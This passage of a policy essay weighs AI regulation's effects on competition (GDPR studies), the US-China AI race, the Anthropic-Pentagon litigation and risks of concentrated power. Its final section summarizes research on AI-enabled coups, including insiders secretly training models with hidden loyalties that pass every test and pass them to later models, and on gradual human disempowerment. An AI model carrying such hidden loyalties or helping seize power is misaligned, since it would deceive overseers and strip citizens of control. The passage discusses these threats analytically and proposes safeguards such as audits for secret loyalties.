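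A benefits agency could run a much better study while introducing a new tool by assigning its offices by lottery to three groups. The first would use the tool immediately, the second would wait six months, and the third would wait six months while independent testers examined the tool and fixed any problems they found. Reviewers who did not know which group an office belonged to would then check a random sample of decisions from every office, including decisions nobody had appealed. Comparing the second and third groups once both were using the tool would measure the effect of testing. Comparing the first and second groups over the whole period would measure the effect of delay, including any benefit people missed while they waited.

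For private hiring, researchers could send matched fictitious applications, identical except for names that suggest a different race or sex, to the same national employers in New York and in cities without an audit law. The change in New York's gap in callbacks, minus the change elsewhere, would estimate the law's effect:

effect = (gap after − gap before) in New York − (gap after − gap before) elsewhere.

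A negative number would mean that the law had reduced discrimination, assuming the gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison requires data from before July 2023, which researchers can no longer collect. They could still make it for Colorado if they sent the first applications before January 1. In Europe they have until December 2027, but comparing tools released before and after that date would be unreliable, because developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to release early.

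## Whether regulation strengthens the largest firms

A rule that protects job applicants can also put some makers of hiring software out of business. If the companies that close are mostly small, the largest ones gain customers and face fewer competitors. This could happen because small companies cannot afford to comply, or because large ones help write the rules. Opponents of AI regulation often predict this outcome, and it should worry anti-monopolists too.

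### Why the same rule costs a small company more

Some compliance costs barely depend on how much a company sells. Whether it has a hundred customers or a million, it needs a lawyer to interpret the law and someone to keep the records. Suppose these costs come to $2 million a year, and every company makes a 10 percent profit before paying them.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit before | Profit after |
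|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $1 million | –$1 million |
| $100 million | 2% | $10 million | $8 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $998 million |

A company with profit margin m needs revenue above F/m to cover a fixed cost F, which here means more than $20 million. The smallest company could try to raise its prices, but its customers could switch to its largest rival, whose costs have hardly changed. The largest company may even gain overall. It would recover its $2 million if the customers of failed rivals brought it $20 million in extra sales, which is 0.2 percent of its revenue.

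In practice, compliance costs rise with company size, because a bigger company has more products and records to check. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys on the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The estimates range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. That would be 17 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, and 0.7 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The small company's burden would be 24 times as heavy relative to revenue, which is still a large gap but far smaller than the thousandfold difference in the table.

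### Regulatory capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in his 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. A rule that blocks new competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each customer only a few dollars, so only the companies lobby. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

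AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, which fits Stigler's theory and the suspicion behind Vance's "Trojan horse" remark. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. That bill would have applied mainly to companies like them, so it offered them little protection from smaller rivals.

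Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in AI policy. Fifteen said that the industry exerts influence by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy. They mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Interviews cannot measure how often lobbying succeeds. But if the experts are right, capture can also keep a legislature from passing a law, so a government that doesn't regulate AI may still be captured.

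Companies can gain from both strict and lax rules, so their support for a bill is weak evidence of whether it would entrench them. Which developers the bill covers is a better guide. A license that every developer needs would shelter the companies that already have one, while a duty that applies only to the largest developers would not.

### What the GDPR did to competition

The GDPR is the best natural experiment on this question. It imposed broadly the same duties on companies of all sizes on May 25, 2018, so economists could compare markets before and after. Companies must limit the personal data they collect, have a legal basis such as consent for using it, and let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

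Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they scanned more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to browse from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used about 15 percent fewer vendors. The market's HHI, a measure of concentration, rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors it rose 25 percent.

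Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration, which fell slightly among the other vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 99 percent kept Google's. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 percent, but Google's smaller rivals lost proportionally more.

The small vendors lost these customers because websites were choosing which suppliers to keep and may have considered Google better or legally safer, not because compliance costs had bankrupted the vendors. Regulation can therefore help large companies by making customers cautious, even if complying costs their small rivals nothing. Similarly, a hospital that feared liability could buy AI from Microsoft rather than a start-up.

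The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018. Vendor use and overall concentration were back to where they had started, though advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less cautious when they saw no penalties. Johnson and colleagues had no suitable group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they trust the sudden change in the first week more than anything later. They also counted websites rather than money, so their results cannot show whether Google earned more or raised its prices.

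In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. Those that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so few people would have missed them. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

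In a 2022 response, researchers at the University of Oxford argue that Google caused most of the disappearances. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps around the same time, and the number of apps in Apple's store did not drop in the same way. A comparison by Janßen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In the year after the GDPR, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. This could mean that the law had the same effect almost everywhere or that something else was removing apps.

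The number of new apps also fell in Apple's store, which makes it less likely that Google caused the decline. In a survey of German developers, one in eleven respondents said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The study shows that fewer challengers appeared, which might strengthen the largest companies later, but it did not measure whether large developers gained market share.

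New companies also need investors. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States. The drop was 30 percent for companies up to three years old and 31 percent for those that relied more on data.

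This study has a proper comparison group, but the GDPR may have affected that group too. Suppose both regions had 100 deals a month, and ten moved from Europe to America. Europe would then have 90 deals and America 110. That is 18 percent fewer for Europe, even though it lost only 10 percent of its deals. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors pulled back from the EU and favored companies closer to home. The original estimate may therefore overstate how much investment Europe lost. The original study's data also end less than a year after the law took effect.

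Studies of profits support the claim that small companies suffered more under the GDPR, but their estimates of its overall cost differ. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that small and medium-sized European companies that depended on data did worst in the first year. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper, estimated that profits fell by 8 percent among all companies exposed to the law and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. In the published version, Frey and Presidente (2024) reported a 2.1 percent fall in technology companies' profits and no fall in their sales. The later estimate is much smaller, though the two cover different groups of companies.

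Demirer and colleagues also estimated a small overall cost, using seven years of records from a cloud provider. They estimated that the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive for European companies, and that the increase was smaller for larger companies. Because data is a small part of most companies' spending, production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. But they measured only variable costs, which grow with output, and the biggest burden on a small company may be a fixed cost, such as the salary of a data protection officer.

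By contrast, at least one study, Yang's *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (2025), found that the GDPR significantly reduced concentration among social media companies in the EU between 2015 and 2020, and affected large companies more.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, reviewed this research in *GDPR* (2025). It cautions that most studies cover digital advertising and similar businesses, where the law's effects were unusually strong, and that researchers often cannot separate those effects from the effects of big companies' own policies. It still lists the difference between large and small companies as a key result. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks, so its judgment on this point carries some weight. The evidence is fairly good that the GDPR was harder on small and new companies at first, but it remains unclear whether the law permanently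 strengthened the largest ones.

### How far this applies to AI

The GDPR research most relevant to AI compares patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Its results, summarized in VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), suggest that the law reduced AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established companies, while encouraging inventions that need less data. CNIL interprets the same research more favorably, as evidence that the law's net effect on innovation may be statistically insignificant.

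Regulation cannot explain most of the concentration in AI so far. OpenAI and Anthropic already depended on larger companies for computing power when the EU's AI Act came into force, and the United States still has few AI statutes.

The arithmetic in the table also depends on computing costs. A compliance cost of $2 million would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.2 percent to that of a $1 billion run, so a company that can afford either run can afford to comply. But the same $2 million would add a third to the $6 million that Buterin cites for DeepSeek's model, so compliance will become a more important barrier if training becomes cheaper.

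Serious safety work may also cost far more than $2 million. Anthropic moved about 100 staff to such work. If each cost $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $50 million a year. Delaying a release is also expensive. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has no other product would need $30 million to survive a 90-day hold, while Google could rely on its advertising revenue.

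Fixed costs probably matter most for rules on use, because these also cover small companies that build hiring or credit software on top of someone else's model. There are several estimates of what the AI Act will cost such companies, all of them from 2021, before the EU had settled the final text:

- Researchers led by the think tank CEPS, working for the European Commission, estimated a maximum of about €29,000 a year for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17 percent. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.
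- The Commission's own impact assessment used lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify that it complied.
- The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. It warned that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit.

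The €400,000 is roughly the cost of setting up the most expensive quality management system and running it for a year. The CEPS researchers objected that the think tank had misused their numbers. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and many companies already have quality management. But for a small company that has to set up quality management from nothing, €400,000 is a reasonable upper estimate for the first year. A company with 50 high-risk systems could spread the same cost over all of them, at €8,000 each, so the Act imposes a fixed cost that favors large companies.

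### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Europe has strict technology laws and few technology giants, which many people take as proof that the laws are to blame. The newsletter Silicon Continent argues that the GDPR does Europe's technology industry more harm than good, citing former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

In her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford disputes that regulation explains why Europe's technology companies lag behind American ones, and she blames four other problems. Differences in language and law make it harder for a start-up to expand across Europe than across the United States. Europe's capital markets offer less money to risky companies, its bankruptcy laws and attitudes toward failure are harsher, and it attracts fewer talented immigrants. The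 timing also supports her argument, because Amazon, Google and Facebook had all become dominant before the EU passed the GDPR in 2016.

Bocconi University's *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid* also finds that the gap is in private funding, since the EU and the United States spend similar public sums. Regulation could still be a cause, because strict laws can deter private investors, as the fall in venture deals suggests. But that fall is too small to explain the gap. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2023 at about $67 billion in the United States and $11 billion in the EU and Britain together. If the GDPR had cut European investment by 26 percent, reversing the cut would raise it to only about $15 billion.

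Bradford's argument is therefore convincing about Europe's overall lag, but less convincing as evidence that regulation is harmless to small companies. American companies must also follow EU rules when they sell in Europe, but an American start-up can grow at home first, while a European one usually has to comply from the beginning.

### Rules that spare smaller companies

Exempting small companies from a rule removes the burden that would have put them out of business, but it gives them a reason to stay small. Suppose companies make a 10 percent margin, and the $2 million duty applies only to those with at least $100 million in revenue. A company just below the line would make a profit of about $10 million, and one just above it about $8 million. A company that crossed the line would not get back to a $10 million profit until its revenue reached $120 million. Something like this has happened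 in France, where many labor laws apply once a company has 50 employees. In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusual number of French companies stop growing just short of that size.

Small companies can also do serious harm. A biased tool harms the applicants it rejects however small the company that built it, and a small developer could release a dangerous open-weight model. It therefore makes more sense to exempt small companies from paperwork than from safety tests.

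Another option is to make regulatory costs grow with revenue. A charge of 0.1 percent of revenue would be $10,000 for a company that takes in $10 million and $10 million for one that takes in $10 billion, with no sudden jump to discourage growth. But a proper safety test of a given model costs about the same whoever built it, so a government could use the charge to subsidize public testing for small companies. This would reduce their costs without lowering the standard, though they might have to wait if the testing body had too few staff.

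Fines based on worldwide revenue can discourage companies from staying in a market where they earn little. Under the GDPR, fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue, which is 4 percent of European revenue for a company that earns everything in Europe but 80 percent for one that earns only 5 percent of its revenue there. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than those with mostly European users, and suspect that this was the reason. A foreign AI company in that position might leave Europe, and its European customers would have one fewer alternative to the market leader.

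CNIL asks whether regulators should deliberately enforce the law differently for large and small companies, or whether focusing on the greatest risks is enough. Focusing on risk would often lead regulators to the largest companies anyway, since those affect the most people. But small companies cannot rely on lenient enforcement when they plan, because an official may withdraw it.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

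According to ICLE, a law and economics institute, Draghi called for an assessment of how regulation affects small companies, an area where he thought the Commission had traditionally fallen short. The AI Act's postponed duties give researchers time to prepare a good one. Before December 2027, they could record the revenue, prices and compliance spending of companies that sell hiring software, and of companies that sell comparable products the Act mostly doesn't regulate, such as payroll software.

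If regulation strengthens the largest companies, their share of hiring software revenue should rise faster than their share of payroll software revenue, and stay higher through several years of real enforcement. If both shares rise equally, the cause is probably something else, such as large companies bundling their products. Researchers would also have to ask customers why they switched, because the GDPR's effects on websites came at least partly from cautious buyers.

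Frontier developers are too few for a statistical comparison, so the best evidence would come from companies that tried to compete and gave up. Their budgets and negotiations with investors could show whether they lacked money for compliance or for computers. Lighter regulation would not have kept them in the market if they could not pay for the computers.

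## Whether a race with authoritarian states protects democracy

The Trump administration's argument that racing protects democracy depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but narrowly enough that it could fall behind.
2. Slowing American development by law would lose that lead.
3. A Chinese lead would harm democracies.
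4. Racing leaves democratic checks intact at home.

### How far ahead the United States is

At the start of 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Sacks and Amodei gave similar estimates later in the year, so the lead has probably neither disappeared nor grown much. Both men have an interest in the answer, but they want opposite policies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

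This lead is only in the quality of the best models. The White House predicted that the country with the most users would set the standards. If so, the United States could lose the contest to set them even while it has the best model, because China's open-weight models are popular.

Export controls are probably one reason for the gap. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, for the Chinese market, and a year later the department banned that too. DeepSeek trained its leading model of December 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, which suggests that good engineering can make up for part of a shortage. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that year that the chip ban, rather than money, was the company's problem.

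Export controls can preserve a lead without American developers moving faster, so a government can combine them with restraint at home, as Amodei recommends. A government that thought democracy depended on the lead would presumably keep the controls strict. Yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the sales also give Chinese developers more computing power.

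### Whether a slowdown would lose the lead

Some of this is arithmetic. If the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal pace, while China continues at full speed, China catches up after

L / (1 − s) months.

The table applies this to a nine-month lead and to Amodei's proposed 60-day wait, again assuming developers normally produce a new model every 90 days.

| American policy | Pace (s) | Months until China catches up |
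|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 0 | 9 |
| 60-day wait, all research stops | 0.60 | 22.5 |
| 60-day wait, research continues at 80% pace | 0.88 | about 76 |

A long pause would therefore lose the lead within a year, but a waiting period might take more than six years to do so.

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, because its developers partly learn from American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. However, the formula treats every month of progress as equally valuable. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now, and Sacks's fear of small delays would be more reasonable.

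An agreement with China would change the case for racing, but the two governments have barely started working toward one. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that a September summit between Trump and Xi led to plans for a channel to handle AI incidents and for AI talks in November, but no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

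The Cold War is a mixed precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and banned all but underground nuclear tests that August, but they did not limit their missiles until 1972.

### Surveillance in China and abroad

The best evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian governments comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought significantly more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

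Governments buy face recognition software where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The economists used the weather to test this instead. People are more likely to protest on a fine day, but this effect was significantly weaker in areas that had already bought a lot of the software, so it probably suppressed protest. This is uncertain because the data come from news reports, and censors may have kept more protests out of the news in the most closely watched areas.

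The spending on repression also paid for innovation. Companies that won a government contract for face recognition produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after the contract than in the two years before. These included products for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. This weakens the hope that authoritarian countries will fall behind because they stifle their inventors.

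*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a second study by the same economists, examined 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the face recognition deals and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of unrest, while American AI exports showed no such pattern. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. But a government that is already becoming more authoritarian may also want more cameras, so this does not prove that the technology caused the decline.

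These studies are good evidence that Chinese surveillance technology harms people in China, and weaker evidence that it harms fragile democracies. They give little support for racing to build the most capable models, because software that can identify protesters has been on sale for years and a longer American lead in those models would not take it off the market.

Supporters of racing also fear that a government with far better AI could coerce even strong democracies. Nobody can test this, because no country has had such an advantage in AI. The nearest precedent may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. Superintelligence might be more useful for coercion than a small nuclear arsenal, because its owner could use it every day without starting a war.

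### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how a race affects safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

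Consider two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would be worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore try to overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. At that level, the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e.

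When two closely matched teams hate each other (Δ = 0.1, e = 1), a leader that chose full safety could lose to a follower with a safety level just below 0.9, and the follower would prefer that risk to certain defeat. The leader would foresee this and cut its own safety, but the follower could cut further. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.1, because the follower cannot go below zero. The risk of disaster is then 90 percent. With a larger lead (Δ = 0.8), the leader is secure at a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 percent.

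| | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched teams (Δ = 0.1) | 90% | 80% |
| Clear leader (Δ = 0.8) | 20% | 0% |

The model supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead makes AI safer. But halving enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead, so officials make the race more dangerous when they convince both countries that defeat would be a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

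Whether the United States counts as a clear leader depends on how long safety work takes. If full safety required one extra year of work, a nine-month lead would be a Δ of 0.75. If it required ten years, the same lead would be a Δ of less than 0.1. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long this work would take.

The model omits most of what governments could do about a race. Its teams cannot make agreements, inspect each other or steal each other's work, and they run the race only once, so they never learn from a smaller accident. It also assumes that a dictatorship and a democracy would produce the same result if they won with the same level of safety, so it cannot show whether an American victory would be worth the extra risk.

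### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take on that question in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude that the race is a mistake. The case for the race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow:

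- A government that sees its rival about to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first, so the race could start the war it was meant to win.
- Developers in a hurry have less time to learn how to control a system that, by assumption, can defeat any army.
- Whoever did control it could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters as well as foreign enemies.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. For illustration, give mutual restraint a value of 4, racing alone 3, a race between both countries 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

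4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would do better to race however much it trusted its rival. Supporters of racing tend to see the situation this way, as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends on whether a country could expect to gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war and loss of control make that unlikely. Even if so, a trust dilemma can still end in a race, because each government needs good evidence of what the other is doing, and a hotline provides little.

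Their argument is less effective against people who expect AI to bring large but not decisive advantages. If AI only makes a country richer and its army somewhat better, its rivals are unlikely to start a war over it. But a country could then also survive coming second, which makes it harder to justify giving up democratic checks to come first.

### Secrecy and emergency powers

A government in a race has good reasons to hide its work, possibly even from the people who are supposed to oversee it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wasteful military spending, asked about a huge site in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him to leave it alone, and he did. The site made plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in 1945. The secrecy may well have been justified in wartime, but AI has many more civilian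 uses than plutonium, so comparable secrecy about AI would keep far more from the public.

Emergency powers let a president act without waiting for Congress. Courts can block such actions. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. But judges often defer to the government on national security, partly because they know less about the threat than the government does.

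### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how well those checks work for AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

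On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the second threat would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than dangerous to it.

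Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon's side has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove Amodei. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may decline military work but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in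 January, though Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, US agencies have bought location data from brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A model could combine such purchases into a detailed profile of almost anyone. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore leaves officials much freedom. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

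The government had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company challenged the label in two courts. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them and had denied it due process. Anthropic had no way to alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. A day after the formal decision to label Anthropic a risk, the official whose memo had justified it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

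On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind that label, passed in 2018, defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a risk without bad motives, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

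Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning seems justified, because every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any AI supplier that keeps a restriction the Pentagon dislikes. The ruling can also affect non-military work. Lawyers responded to it by advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

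The dispute is weaker evidence that racing itself caused the pressure. In court, the Pentagon argued mainly about control of military operations, not China, and a government that was not racing might have made the same demands. Still, judges deferred more to the government because of an outside threat. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If courts came to treat competition with China as a similar emergency, that emergency could last for decades.

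On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

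## Whether faster progress concentrates power

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, but it still needed another company to accept them. Powerful people are easier to restrain when they depend on others to cooperate. Faster AI progress could weaken that restraint in three ways. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. It could make governments and companies less dependent on ordinary workers, and so less inclined to serve them. And a developer could use its AI to speed up its own research until no rival could catch up.

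### Seizing power without soldiers

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit did not carry out the plan to storm the parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people seize power without the cooperation of many others. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys no one else. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and an army might buy it after it passed every test. If that model helped to train later ones, they could inherit its loyalty. A few people could also keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing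 weapons.

Suppose a plot needs n people, and each independently has a probability q of refusing and exposing it. The plot succeeds with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6 percent chance of success. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 60 percent. But soldiers watch what their comrades do and may obey or refuse together, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

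Copies of an AI model would also act alike. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse, and an automated army could be harder to misuse than a human one. But whoever trained the model could change the behavior of every copy at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules that bar AI from helping with coups, audits that check models for secret loyalties, and more than one group to have access to the most capable systems. The Pentagon dispute was partly about who gets to write such rules.

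No army has replaced its soldiers with AI yet, so legislatures still have time to act. Faster progress shortens that time, and an army racing a rival has a reason to deploy AI models before anyone has checked them for hidden loyalties. Slower progress helps only if someone uses the extra time to write rules and can enforce them.

### When institutions no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think governments serve citizens partly because they need them. A state that needed taxpayers, recruits and officials had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and most taxes came from its owners' profits, a government would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Automated police could also make protest much harder. Elections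 might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

Competition pushes institutions to rely on AI instead of people, even if nobody likes the result. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Voters could try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from automation could spend some of those profits lobbying against them.

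The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to cause it. Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. Its example is encouraging for countries that decide how to share the income from AI before most of it arrives.

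The influence of retired people is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Most no longer work, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because human judges, officials and soldiers enforce the result, and that AI might replace those people too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This assumption is weak because a slow change gives voters many chances to notice and interrupt it. Voters are most likely to miss those chances if the economy is booming, which Kulveit and colleagues expect in the milder version of their scenario.

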